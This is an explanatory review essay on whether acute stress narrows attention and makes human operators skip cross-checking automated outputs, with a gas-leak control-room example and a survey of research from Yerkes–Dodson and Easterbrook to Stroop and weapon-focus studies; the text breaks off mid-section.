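# Attentional narrowing under acute stress and the loss of cross-checking of automated outputs

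## What is cross-checking, and what counts as acute stress?

People who supervise machines often use automated aids to work out what is going on, such as a cockpit system that identifies a failing engine or software that marks a suspect patch on a scan. These aids are sometimes wrong, and their users are supposed to catch the errors by looking at other evidence, but they don't always do so. One explanation is that an emergency puts the operator under stress, which reduces the range of information the operator uses, so the operator doesn't check the other evidence. Psychologists call that reduction attentional narrowing. Whether the explanation is right depends a good deal on what "checking" and "stress" mean, and researchers use both words in several ways.

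Suppose an operator is alone in the control room of a regional gas network at three in the morning, after hours without incident. An alarm sounds, and a diagnostic aid displays "Leak in section 12, close the inlet valve" on the main screen. The message is based on a single pressure sensor. The aid doesn't use the flow gauges at each end of the section, but the operator can check them by opening two more screens, which takes about twenty seconds in all. The gauges would show more gas entering than leaving if there were a leak, and equal flows if the pressure sensor had failed. Closing the valve would cut off a town's heating in January, but leaving it open during a real leak could kill someone.

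A sudden shift from boredom to alarm is realistic. In *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026) interviewed six dispatchers at a German energy company. The dispatchers described quiet stretches of passive monitoring, followed by network failures that brought several tasks and too much information at once. They said the sudden change was especially exhausting.

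The message on the main screen is an automated output, meaning a diagnosis, classification, recommendation or text that a machine presents to a person. The flow gauges are an independent source, meaning they provide information about the same matter without depending on the automated output. A second screen that repeated the same pressure reading would seem to confirm the message but would add no information. Cross-checking means consulting an independent source and comparing it with the automated output before acting. This takes more than a glance, because the operator has to open one gauge, remember the reading while she opens the other, and compare the difference with the aid's diagnosis. The alarm, the message and the gauge readings are all cues, meaning pieces of information a person could use in a task.

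If the sensor has failed and the operator closes the valve, she makes a commission error, meaning she acts on an automated output that is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who received this advice, 75% followed it, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no warning. The operator makes one if gas is leaking and the flow readings have drifted apart, but she does nothing because the aid shows no warning.

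### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is relying on an automated output instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Some researchers use the term for the resulting errors, but it helps to distinguish the habit from the errors, because an operator who never checks the gauges does the same thing when the aid is right, and nobody notices.

Jovchevski and colleagues define automation bias more narrowly. They require contrary evidence that the operator could have recognised as contrary, given the expertise the job calls for. If bad design or an unreasonable workload puts that evidence practically out of reach, they say the error isn't automation bias. This definition suits their purpose, which is partly to work out when an operator deserves blame. It works less well for explaining behaviour, because it implies that strain severe enough to make checking impossible could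 never cause the bias. A psychologist who wants to know why an operator didn't open the gauges has to count those cases too.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so a skipped check does not prove complacency by itself. Suppose the aid is wrong in one alarm out of a hundred, and a needless closure wastes six hours of a repair crew's time, or 21,600 seconds. Skipping the check then wastes an average of 216 seconds of crew time per alarm, while looking at the gauges takes twenty seconds. Leaving aside the harm from delay when the leak is real, the operator ought to look. If the aid were wrong once in ten thousand alarms, the expected loss would fall to about two seconds, and skipping the check could be sensible.

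Researchers disagree about how far complacency and automation bias differ. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) report that some researchers stress the different circumstances that produce them, while Parasuraman and Manzey see both as products of the same attentional and decision-making mechanisms. Romeo and Conti treat the terms as interchangeable for simplicity. Under the definitions above, the terms still differ, because complacency describes how often someone checks over many occasions, while automation bias describes how someone reaches a particular decision.

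A more useful division here is whether the person looks at the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when the person never consults that evidence, and strong automation bias when the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. The gas operator who closes the valve without opening the gauge screens shows the weak kind. If she had opened them, read two matching flows and still closed the valve, she would have shown the strong kind. "Weak" refers to how little thought goes into the decision, and the harm may be just as great.

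Their example of the weak kind is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have verified the advice.

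As an example of the strong kind, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with help from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the system's. They replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 of those cases and became more accurate in the other 29. Jovchevski and colleagues consider trust excessive when it exceeds what the system deserves, however unsure the person feels. However, the experts may simply have doubted themselves and deferred sensibly, a reading that gets some support from the 29 cases in which deferring improved their accuracy.

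Skipped checks therefore belong to weak automation bias, and this limits what attentional narrowing could explain. A person who loses cues under stress might well never open a gauge, but it is harder to see why losing cues would make her override a number she has read and understood. In an intermediate case, she opens both gauges but never really compares them. Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who commit such errors give the contrary information too little weight or fail to take it in.

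### Acute stress and its neighbours

*Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004), a literature review for NASA, found no agreed definition of stress. Some researchers still use the word for outside pressures on a person, such as heat or a deadline, and others for the person's reaction. *Assessment of the human response to acute mental stress* (Ernst, Scherpf and colleagues, 2023) adopts the ergonomics standard ISO 10075-1, which reserves "mental stress" for the outside influences and calls their immediate effect on the person "mental strain".

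Staal adopts the psychologist Joseph McGrath's 1976 definition of stress, which has three elements: how a person perceives the demand, their ability to cope with it, and the importance of coping. The gas operator faces a fault she must deal with at once, has perhaps never isolated a leak alone, and knows that a town depends on her. If she knew the alarm was a drill, she would face the same demand but might feel hardly any stress, because failing would not matter. Acute stress is short-lived. Ernst and colleagues say it lasts up to a few hours, while chronic stress lasts months or years.

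Since this definition depends heavily on appraisal, the same alarm can stress one person more than another. McGrath (1971) wrote in *Social and Psychological Factors in Human Stress*, the final report of a five-year research programme, that "one man's threat is another man's challenge." One of the programme's studies suggests that veterans are not necessarily calmer than novices. Randall Lowe and McGrath followed the batters of a four-team Little League baseball league through a season and recorded their heart and breathing rates. Experience improved the boys' batting directly, without lowering the stress that the researchers inferred from those measures. A veteran operator may likewise be just as stressed as a novice and still remember to check the gauges.

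Researchers can measure the appraisal by asking people about it. *Work stressors associated with mental health, well-being and intention to leave*, a study of ambulance staff in England, used two questions with six-point answers, one on how demanding the work was and one on how able the person felt to cope. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives a score from −5 to 5, and a negative score means the person appraised the work as a threat. The method leaves out McGrath's third element, importance. The questions also concerned work in general, whereas a study of acute stress would have to ask about a particular moment.

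Heart rate measures arousal, the general level of bodily and mental activation. Stress raises arousal, but so does climbing stairs. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, tested 79 soldiers on memory, orientation and shooting tasks in virtual reality. In one session a belt gave them an electric shock when they made a mistake, and in the other it only vibrated. The threat of shock raised bodily arousal but did not change the emotions the soldiers reported or the slower hormonal response that releases cortisol. By McGrath's definition, it is doubtful that the threat put them under much stress. The difference between stress and arousal matters for the theory because Easterbrook's cue-utilization hypothesis of 1959 starts from arousal. It claims that rising emotional arousal reduces the range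 of cues a person uses.

Fatigue can accompany stress, but the two are different. Rey-Becerra and colleagues use two separate scales of arousal, one running from alertness to fatigue and the other from calmness to tension. An operator at the end of a dull night shift may already be fatigued when an alarm makes her very tense. If she then doesn't check the gauges, it will be hard to tell whether fatigue or tension was responsible.

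Workload is the amount a task or set of tasks demands of a person at one time, and time pressure is a limit on the time available. Neither has to be stressful. Staal reports a formula by Hendy, Farrell and East that ties them together:

decision time = task load ÷ processing rate

time pressure = decision time ÷ time available

Suppose the operator has six items to deal with, two on the main screen and four in opening and reading the gauges. At five seconds each, she needs thirty seconds. If she has a minute, the ratio of time needed to time available is 0.5 and she can finish. If she has twenty seconds, the ratio is 1.5 and she has to leave something out. Hendy and colleagues think every influence on workload comes down to this ratio. But the ratio doesn't include whether the outcome matters to her, so it can't measure stress in McGrath's sense.

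The same example shows the difference between what Staal calls the direct and indirect effects of a stressor. With twenty seconds, she cannot finish the check however calm she is, which is a direct effect. With a minute, she has time to open both gauges, but the deadline may make her anxious, and the anxiety may take up attention that the check needs. If she leaves the gauges closed for that reason, the effect is indirect. Staal notes that studies of time pressure, noise and other stressors rarely separate the two, because doing so is hard. An experiment in which people check less under a deadline may therefore show only the effect of having too little time, and nothing about stress.

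### How laboratories induce stress

To study acute stress under controlled conditions, researchers have to induce it. One method is threat of electric shock, in which they warn participants that a shock may come during certain stretches of the task. *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning* used only four shocks in 480 trials, because the method relies on anticipation. Another method is noise, in which participants hear an unpleasant sound they cannot control. In the Trier Social Stress Test, participants give a speech and then do mental arithmetic before judges. *Smelling the romantic partner's natural body odor* allotted five minutes to each part, with a camera running and two judges in white coats who kept their faces neutral.

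These methods are not interchangeable. Loud noise can affect the task directly by drowning out an alarm. A shock that punishes mistakes, as in the experiment by Cantelon and colleagues, gives people a reason to be careful as well as afraid, so they might check more. The methods also vary in strength. Ernst and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many studies, which found the largest cortisol responses where other people judged the participants, where the task was new or beyond their control, and where their performance had consequences for them. Many of these conditions are present in the gas operator's night. Cantelon and colleagues warn that most laboratory methods are mild compared with what soldiers face in training and operations, and they are probably mild compared with a real leak too.

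Does acute stress make people cross-check less? If so, does the range of cues she uses narrow until it excludes the gauges, does she forget the first reading before she can compare it with the second, or does she decide that the valve cannot wait?

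## What did Easterbrook claim about emotion and the use of cues?

The idea that stress narrows the range of cues a person uses grew out of a dispute among psychologists in the 1950s about whether emotion organises or disorganises behaviour. There was evidence for both views, and Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, tried to reconcile them. He argued that emotional arousal always reduces the number of cues in use, which helps with some tasks and hurts with others. A frightened person may do one simple task better because she ignores everything else, but may do badly at a job that requires her to keep track of several things.

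Easterbrook's paper used only existing results, from hungry rats to people tracking a moving target, and described them all in terms of the "range of cue utilization". He defined this range as the total number of cues in a situation that a person or animal observes, stays oriented towards, responds to or associates with a response (quoted in Fennell, 1970, *Selective Attention and Incidental Learning*, a doctoral dissertation on Easterbrook's hypothesis). Central cues are immediately relevant to the task, while peripheral cues are relevant only occasionally or in part. The range shrinks when someone uses the peripheral cues less but keeps using the central ones.

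Easterbrook limited the claim to cases where the direction of behaviour stays the same. If the gas operator stops trying to isolate the leak and runs for the exit, she will ignore the gauges, but the hypothesis doesn't cover her case because her goal has changed.

### The experiments behind the claim

Some of the most useful evidence came from experiments in which people did two tasks at once. Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin (1952) had people continuously track a target while watching for occasional signals at the edge of their vision. Kahneman (1973) recounts in *Arousal and Attention* that when the experimenters raised the pay for both tasks, people tracked better but did worse on the signals, even though they had no obvious financial reason to neglect them. Bursill (1958) found a similar shift when people worked in extreme heat and humidity.

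Callaway and his colleagues used drugs to change people's arousal and had them judge size, among other tasks. Judging the size of a distant object takes some information about its distance, so the task can show whether people are using the surroundings as well as the object. Callaway concluded that atropine, which lowers arousal, tended to improve people's registration of peripheral cues, and that amphetamine had the opposite effect. This work began in 1953 but continued after Easterbrook's paper, so only part of it was available to him.

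Other evidence came from studies of incidental learning, in which experimenters told people to learn one thing and later tested them on something else that had been present. People with a stronger motive learned less of the extra material, although they learned the assigned material at least as well.

Bruner, Matter and Papanek (1955) found something similar in rats. They trained the rats to choose between black and white, and towards the end of training they added a second cue, a simple alternation from one trial to the next. Then they removed the difference in brightness, so that only the alternation could guide the rats. Rats that had trained while moderately hungry learned faster than those that had been very hungry, apparently because the moderately hungry rats had already picked up some of the pattern.

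Fennell points out two possible explanations for the rat experiment. Hunger may have narrowed the rats' attention from the start, or the hungrier rats may have begun with equally broad attention, mastered black and white sooner, and then stopped taking in anything else. Bruner also found that rats that kept practising long after mastering the task missed the alternation too, which gives some support to the second explanation. The difference matters for the gas operator because a veteran who has handled hundreds of alarms might ignore the gauges out of long practice, without being stressed.

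Easterbrook took both his definition and his generalisation from the tracking and learning experiments, so those experiments can't count as an independent test of the generalisation. They are also only loosely about emotion. They all involved an increase in "drive", an older term for the force of a motive, such as hunger or the wish for money. A person who stands to earn more for good tracking may be highly motivated without feeling threatened, and by McGrath's definition she would be under stress only if she doubted her ability to cope. The generalisation could plausibly extend from drive to fear, but most of these experiments didn't test whether it did.

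Easterbrook also applied the idea to people looking for gaps in circles, to people identifying pictures in very dim light, and to clinical reports that anxious patients have a restricted field of vision. He thought that in all of these cases people took in less information in total. Fennell doubts that the cases belong together. Someone who misses a gap may have looked at every circle but seen each one less clearly, which is different from using fewer cues. She suspects that Easterbrook defined the range as a number of cues partly so that cases like this would fit.

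### How a shrinking range produces an inverted U

Easterbrook then set out to explain why performance often improves with arousal up to a point and then gets worse, forming an upside-down U on a graph. He argued that arousal reduces the number of cues in use, which in turn affects performance. He assumed that using irrelevant cues alongside relevant ones makes a response less effective, and that irrelevant cues drop out first as the number of cues falls.

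Suppose a calm person attends to ten cues during a task that needs only four of them, so the needed cues make up 40% of what she attends to. If arousal shrinks her range to seven, she loses three useless cues and the needed share rises to 57%. At four cues, it reaches 100%. Her performance should improve up to this point because she has fewer distractions. When the range falls to two, she loses half the needed cues and her performance suffers.

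A simple score makes the curve visible. Easterbrook didn't propose this formula, and others would serve as well, but it follows his assumptions:

score = (needed cues in use ÷ all cues in use) × (needed cues in use ÷ cues the task needs)

The first fraction falls when irrelevant cues are used, and the second falls when needed cues are missing. With seven cues in use, the score for the four-cue task is 4/7 × 4/4, or 0.57. With two in use, it is 2/2 × 2/4, or 0.50. The table compares this task with a simpler one that needs two cues, and arousal rises from the top row to the bottom.

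| Cues in use | Score when the task needs four | Score when the task needs two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The two columns can be compared by where they peak, but not by their scores, which leave out how hard each task is in other ways. The four-cue task peaks at a range of four, while the two-cue task keeps improving until the range narrows to two. A person should therefore tolerate more arousal in a simple task than in a complex one.

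Easterbrook's explanation is less convincing for the rising side of the curve than for the falling side. Kahneman objects that it implies a drowsy person does badly because she is too open to experience. He thinks she more likely never properly takes up the task, or doesn't notice how badly she is doing it. For example, it would be odd to say that the gas operator's trouble at three in the morning, before the alarm, is that she attends to too many cues.

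### The Yerkes–Dodson mice

Psychologists call the inverted U the Yerkes–Dodson law, and Hanoch and Vitouch (2004), in *When less is more*, note that Easterbrook's theory has been widely used to explain it. The law goes back to an experiment with forty mice, which Yerkes and Dodson (1908) reported in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*. Each mouse had to choose between a white box and a black one, and received an electric shock if it started into the black one. It had ten trials every morning until it chose white every time for three days in a row. The experimenters varied the strength of the shock and made the choice easier or harder by changing how much the boxes differed in brightness.

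| Difficulty of the choice | Shock strengths tried | Mice per strength | Strength with the fastest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 4 | 420 units, the strongest tried |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | about 300 units |
| Hard | 4 | 2 | 195 units |

Yerkes and Dodson had expected the mice to learn faster as the shock grew stronger, up to the point of injury, so the results of the medium task surprised them. They found that the harder the choice, the weaker the shock that worked best. They also noticed that mice facing strong shocks chose as quickly as the others but less carefully.

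This is a small basis for a general law. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* notes that the paper contained no statistical analysis and that some groups had only two mice, but also that later researchers replicated the findings in cats, rats and people. Staal considers it unclear how well the experimenters calibrated the shocks. This criticism is fair for the medium task, where they worked out the shock strengths only afterwards, but they used equipment they had calibrated for the other two. More awkwardly for the law, the easy task didn't produce an inverted U. Learning was fastest at the strongest shock, and the experimenters went no higher because they didn't want to injure the animals.

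Later psychologists broadened the result. Yerkes and Dodson measured how shock strength affected the speed of learning one habit, but the law named after them is about arousal and performance on any task. Staal adds that writers often use "arousal" to mean stress as well. Stated so broadly, the law is hard to refute. Unless a researcher knows beforehand where the peak lies, she can explain an improvement by saying that people were below it and a decline by saying that they were above it. Kahneman suggests crediting a change to arousal only if it appears under several arousing conditions, such as both noise and stimulant drugs. Even so, he thinks the law holds in an extraordinarily wide range of situations. The Learning Scientists' *Yerkes-Dodson*, a post for teachers, is more sceptical and warns them not to assume that a textbook effect will carry over to their own classrooms.

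Easterbrook's explanation, that arousal harms complex tasks sooner because they need more cues, doesn't fit the mouse study especially well either. The mice had the same two boxes in the easy and hard versions, and only the difference in brightness changed. The hard version needed a finer discrimination but not obviously more cues. Kahneman thought that high arousal both narrows the range of cues used and makes fine discriminations harder, and the second effect seems to fit the mouse study better. If so, the study gives little support to attentional narrowing, though it isn't evidence against it.

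### What narrowing would do in the control room

The gas operator needs four cues to judge the message on her screen: the alarm, the aid's recommendation, and the readings of the two flow gauges. Suppose they rank in that order. If stress cuts her range to two cues, she uses only the alarm and the recommendation, and so she closes the valve. A range of three would hardly be better, because she would have only one of the two readings she has to compare.

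If the aid is right in 99 of 100 alarms, an operator with a range of two cues makes the right decision 99 times, and does so faster than a colleague who opens both gauges. Her supervisor might conclude that she works well under pressure. To detect the narrowing, a researcher would have to record which screens she opened, or make the aid wrong on purpose and see whether she noticed.

Whether she skips the check in this example depends largely on the ranking of the cues. If the gauges came ahead of the recommendation, a range of three would leave her with the alarm and both gauge readings. She would base her decision on the independent evidence and ignore the aid, so stress would have protected her from automation bias. Easterbrook's hypothesis therefore predicts skipped checks only if something puts the independent source at the bottom of the ranking.

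### What makes a cue peripheral?

The experiments that Easterbrook used differ in what made a cue peripheral. In the tracking studies, the cue was off to one side. In some of the learning studies, it was part of the material people were studying, but the experimenter hadn't told them to learn it. In other learning studies, it reached them through a different sense. Location is a poor guide to whether a cue is peripheral, since *Cognitive tunneling* (1983) found some evidence that people under stress could keep up a main task placed at the edge of their vision.

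Easterbrook described peripheral cues as occasionally or partially relevant. This fits the gauges fairly well, because they change the operator's decision only when the aid is wrong, which is seldom. But they are the most relevant cues in the room for judging whether the aid's message is true. A prediction about the gauges therefore depends on whether the operator thinks her job is to respond to the alarm, which makes them peripheral, or to check the aid, which makes them central.

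Easterbrook assumed that narrowing excludes irrelevant cues before relevant ones, but Fennell finds no account of how the process could tell them apart. If narrowing were wholly automatic, it would help only when the right cue happened to fall inside the reduced range. For it to favor relevant cues, the person must be doing some selecting. An operator could hardly judge what a gauge shows to be irrelevant without reading it, but she might go by experience. If the gauges had always agreed with the aid, she would then have a reason to stop checking them.

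The gauges also differ from most of the early peripheral cues in that the operator has to think of them and open two screens before she can see them. People in the tracking experiments only had to notice lights that were already in front of them. A narrower range of attention might well make the operator less likely to think of the gauges and open the screens, but the tracking experiments don't show that.

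### Less capacity or different priorities?

Suppose a calm operator can handle ten units of information at a time and gives six to the main screen and four to the gauges. Under stress, she gives the gauges only two. Her capacity may have fallen to eight units, or she may still have ten and be giving eight to the main screen. An instruction to check the gauges could restore the original division if only her priorities have shifted, but if her capacity has shrunk, it would leave fewer than six units for the main screen.

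Easterbrook described narrowing as a reduction in the total information a person takes in, which suggests lost capacity. Loterre's *Easterbrook's cue-utilization hypothesis*, an entry in a scientific vocabulary, likewise defines narrowing as a reduction in the amount a person can process at once. Fennell replies that the original experiments contain hardly any evidence about that total. They show attention becoming more concentrated on the main task, which is different from taking in less information overall.

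The pay experiment by Bahrick and colleagues fits two accounts. People tracked better as they neglected the lights, which could mean that they shifted their priorities or, on Easterbrook's assumptions, that they lost some distracting cues. Bursill's heat experiment is more informative, because the decline in spotting peripheral signals didn't occur when he emphasised the peripheral task. Kahneman concludes from this and later work that high arousal changes how people allocate attention and leaves peripheral vision intact. That seems the better reading, although the total range of cues people used might still have shrunk if they attended to the signals at the expense of the main task. The dissertation *The Role of Epistemic Motivation in the Link between Arousal and Focus* goes further and denies that arousal always narrows attention.

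Very aroused people are also often easy to distract, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that arousal makes them concentrate. Kahneman resolves this with a distinction from the psychologist Paul Wachtel, who compared attention to a beam of light whose width and movement can vary separately. High arousal seems to narrow the beam, and clinical observation suggests that extreme arousal may also make it jump about more, though the evidence for that is weaker. An operator in this state might glance at the recommendation, a second alarm, the telephone and one of the gauges within a few seconds, without comparing any of them.

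## Does stress narrow attention, and which cues survive?

After 1959, psychologists tested Easterbrook's hypothesis on people who had some reason to be afraid or uncomfortable. In many of these tests, people did two tasks at once, one more important than the other. If fear made people worse at everything, both tasks would suffer, but if it narrowed their attention, they should keep up the important task and neglect the other.

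### Danger and electric shock

Divers were natural candidates because their work is dangerous. *Effects of noise on visual orienting* (Spencer, 1987), a doctoral thesis that reviews much of this research, cites a 1966 study by Weltman and Egstrom, who found narrowing in novice divers who felt they were in danger. According to Staal, the psychologist Alan Baddeley, who also worked with divers, concluded in 1972 that danger harms performance by narrowing attention. Experienced divers suffered less, and Baddeley thought this was because they kept their anxiety down. The Little League batters did not get calmer with experience, so this may not hold for every kind of stress. Divers at depth are also cold and breathing compressed air, which can dull the mind by itself, so it is hard to know how much of the harm comes from fear.

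In 1971 Weltman and two colleagues removed most of these complications by deceiving people. They put participants in a pressure chamber and led them to believe that the pressure was rising to that of a sixty-foot dive, though it stayed the same. The participants had to detect gaps in rings in front of them while watching for a light at the edge of their vision. Their hearts beat faster than those of a control group, and they reported more anxiety. They did about as well as the control group on the rings but missed more of the lights. Since the air was normal, this was probably because they believed they were in danger.

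Bacon (1974) had participants follow a moving target by hand while listening for sounds, and found that the threat of electric shock made them worse at detecting the sounds. A smaller field of view can't explain this decline, because hearing a sound doesn't depend on where someone is looking. Staal reports that Bacon was unsure whether participants also took in more about the target.

### Loud noise

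Noise became the most common way of raising arousal in this research. It increases the adrenaline in people's urine, but someone listening to a loud hiss in a laboratory doesn't necessarily doubt that she can cope. By McGrath's definition, then, many of the noise studies are about arousal but may not be about stress.

The best-known studies are by the psychologist Robert Hockey. He had people track a target while responding to six lights that stretched from the centre to the edge of their vision, the same arrangement that Bursill had used to study heat. He told them to prioritise tracking. Their tracking got worse over the session in quiet, but not in noise. Noise also made them slightly better at detecting the central lights and worse at detecting the outer ones.

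Hockey suspected that people neglected the outer lights because they expected fewer signals there, rather than because their field of view had shrunk. He repeated the experiment in two versions. When the central lights came on more often, noise sped up responses to them and slowed responses to the outer ones. When all the lights were equally likely to come on, noise improved tracking and harmed detection of the lights in general. Noise also improved detection of the outer lights when he made them a high priority. In *Individual differences in performance changes due to loud noise*, Hockey describes the effect as an amplification of people's existing priorities, more general than a narrowing of the visual field.

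Other researchers found similar effects in different tasks. Smith (1985) had people press one of four keys as signals appeared, and noise made them faster on the frequent signals and slower on the rare ones. Hockey and Hamilton (1970) showed people words in different positions on a slide and later asked, without warning, where each word had been. Those who had heard 80-decibel noise remembered the positions less well than those who had heard 55 decibels. Matthews and Canon (1975) observed whether passers-by would help someone who had dropped things. A cast on the person's arm made them more likely to help in quiet, but not in noise. The passers-by had no assigned task, so presumably they noticed the cast only if they had attention to spare.

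There were also failures. Spencer, whose supervisor was Hockey himself, reports that one attempt to replicate the original findings succeeded, by Hartley in 1981, while attempts by Forster and Grierson and by Loeb and Jones, both in 1978, did not. In response, Hockey broadened his hypothesis. He now counted any of these patterns as a sign of greater selectivity:

| Main task | Secondary task |
|---|---|
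| Improves | Stays the same |
| Improves | Gets worse |
| Stays the same | Gets worse |

This definition is reasonable, since in each row performance on the main task improves relative to the secondary one. But it makes the hypothesis easier to confirm and weakens its link to skipped checks. In the top row, performance on the secondary task does not decline. If the gas operator's attention changed this way, she would handle the main screen better and still read the gauges.

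The psychologist Christopher Poulton raised a different objection. He argued that noise harms performance by drowning out useful sounds, such as the clicks of the apparatus, and by interfering with the inner speech people use to remember things. This may explain some results, and in one of his experiments the harm disappeared when he used lower-frequency noise. But it doesn't easily explain why people got worse at one part of a task and better at another when the same sounds accompanied both. Jones also found the usual harm in 1983 with silent apparatus.

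Spencer concluded from his own eleven experiments that noise changed people's strategy, which suggests that it does not act on attention mechanically. He played 90-decibel noise while people responded to targets at different places on a screen. When a cue just before each target told them where to expect it, noise made no difference. When they were told only at the start of a block of trials, they gradually stopped favouring the likely place, but noise helped them to keep favouring it. The cue before each target was a strong, immediate prompt, and may already have concentrated their attention as far as it would go. An alarm message on the main screen is also such a prompt, so stress might increase the attention it gets by less than one would expect.

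### When noise helps

Noise often improves performance on simple watching tasks. Davies and Hockey (1966) gave people a 32-minute visual checking task, and those in 95-decibel noise did better towards the end. Staal cites other studies in which noise helped or did no harm. In one, by Lavine and colleagues (2002), steady noise at 50 decibels seemed to make people tired and worse at scanning, while unpredictable bursts at 90 decibels improved their performance.

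Easterbrook never claimed that arousal is always harmful, and these results count against that idea. A person watching one dial for an hour needs very few cues and mainly struggles to stay interested, so a task with several dials is a fairer test of narrowing. Jerison found that noise of 113 decibels had no effect when people watched one clock for occasional double jumps of its pointer, but clearly reduced the number of jumps they detected when they watched three clocks at once. The gas operator faces both situations during her night. Some noise might help her stay alert before the alarm, but afterwards she has several sources to consult.

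The effect of noise also depends on its volume and on whether it is continuous. Britton and Delay (1989), in *Effects of noise on a simple visual attentional task*, had 30 people scan an array of lights in noise between 50 and 90 decibels. In continuous noise, people detected more lights as the volume rose through the lower levels, then fewer as it rose through the higher ones. In noise that pulsed ten times a second, they detected fewer lights as the volume rose across the whole range. Only the results for continuous noise fit an inverted U, and a researcher who tested just two volumes of it could have found an improvement, a decline or no change.

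### Stress and the Stroop task

If stress makes people ignore unimportant cues, it should help when those cues are distracting. The Stroop task can test this. People see the name of one colour printed in another, such as "red" in blue, and have to identify the colour of the print. They take longer than they do with a row of meaningless symbols, because they can't help reading the word. Psychologists call this delay interference.

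Chajut and Algom set out three competing predictions in *Selective attention improves under stress* (2003). The attention view, which descends from Easterbrook, predicts that people under stress use the irrelevant word less and so do better. The capacity view predicts that they do worse, because stress uses up the resources they need to ignore the word. Ironic process theory also predicts that they do worse, because stress makes what they are trying to ignore come to mind more readily. Selective attention improved, as the attention view predicted, under stressors that included noise, time pressure, difficult tasks and threats to self-esteem. Time pressure and difficulty aren't stress in McGrath's sense, but the range of methods makes the finding more convincing because noise and threats to self-esteem depend less on how much people have to do.

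In *Reduced Stroop Interference Under Stress*, Booth (2018) looked more closely at the cause. He gave 59 Turkish students 240 trials each, during which three one-second beeps sounded. One group expected very loud beeps and heard them at 96 decibels, while the other expected quiet beeps and heard them at 60 decibels. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

| | Quiet beeps | Loud beeps |
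|---|---|---|
| Conflicting colour words | 765 | 736 |
| Rows of symbols | 700 | 714 |
| Interference | 65 | 22 |

The loud beeps cut interference by about two thirds. The group that heard them was not faster overall, which counts against some researchers' suspicion that stressed people respond sooner and so leave the word less time to interfere.

Booth also tested whether stress had made people better at suppressing the word. People who have just ignored the word "blue" are usually a little slower to identify blue print, and stronger suppression should make this delay longer. Booth found no significant change and concluded that people were instead taking in less of the word. But the delay was about 23 milliseconds with quiet beeps and 43 with loud ones, as would be expected if suppression had improved, and his own analysis gave only weak evidence that there was no effect. A second measure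 of control didn't show the expected pattern in either group, so it doesn't help decide between the two explanations. Stress clearly reduced interference from the word, but the reason is still fairly uncertain.

The stress in this experiment was also mild. After the task, the group with loud beeps rated its stress at 38 out of 100, compared with 23 for the other group. Booth notes that people who report feeling anxious, as opposed to people whom an experimenter has put under stress, tend to show more interference. Nobody has convincingly explained this difference, and it is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions about the gas operator, who would face an outside stressor and also be very anxious.

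Recent studies using other stressors have mostly, but not always, found the same. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 male students with and without acute stress and found less Stroop conflict under stress (*EEG Evidence of Acute Stress Enhancing Inhibition Control by Increasing Attention*). Shields, Rivers and colleagues (2019) found in two attention tasks that stressed people responded faster and were no worse at resisting distraction (*Mild acute stress improves response speed without impairing accuracy or interference control*).

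In *Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress*, Duehnen, Vogel and colleagues (2024) used the Trier Social Stress Test to stress some participants. Participants then had to respond to a letter while ignoring another that had appeared just before it. In some blocks the two letters usually matched, which made the early letter a useful hint. Stressed people adjusted to its usefulness about as well as the others did. Their brain activity showed normal early signals of seeing that letter, but the letter did less to prepare a response. They seem to have seen it but made less use of it. If the same thing happened in a control room, a record of which screens the operator opened would not reveal it, because she might open the gauges but give the readings little weight in her decision.

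### Weapons and witnesses

Witnesses to an armed crime often remember the weapon and are worse at remembering the person holding it, an effect psychologists call weapon focus. *Meta-Analytic Review of the Weapon Focus Effect* (Steblay, 1992) pooled 19 tests with 2,082 participants and found that the presence of a weapon made witnesses less accurate. The effect was small (0.13) for picking the culprit out of a lineup and moderate (0.55) for describing the culprit's features, so witnesses evidently retain some information besides the weapon.

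Fear may not explain this effect, because in most of the laboratory studies people only watch slides or a film, and nobody threatens them. *Of guns and geese* (2013), a later meta-analysis, sets out two explanations. One is that the weapon causes arousal, which narrows attention. The other is that a weapon is unusual in most places, and people look longer at unusual things. The psychologist Kerri Pickel separated the two in 1998 by showing people films of a man entering a hair salon with various objects in his hand. They remembered him less well when he carried something out of place, such as a raw chicken, and the degree of threat made little difference.

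*Looking down the barrel of a gun* (Fawcett, Peace and Greve, 2016) considers weapon focus robust enough to guide the criminal justice system, so long as courts consider what the witness expected to see. This emphasis on expectation fits the unusual-object explanation. *Myths of trauma memory* adds that causation may run in the opposite direction from the one Easterbrook proposed. A horrifying sight can both seize attention and cause emotion, so narrowed attention and emotion occur together even if the emotion doesn't cause the narrowing.

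The same problem arises in the control room, where a leak message after hours of silence is both frightening and unusual. If the operator looks at nothing else, stress may be the cause, but a calm operator might also stare at the message because it is unusual.

### What "peripheral" turns out to mean

A cue can be peripheral because it is far from where a person is looking, has low priority in her task, or is not salient (doesn't stand out). The early experiments often combined these properties. In the pressure chamber, for example, the light was both off to one side and less important than the rings. Some later tests separate these properties.

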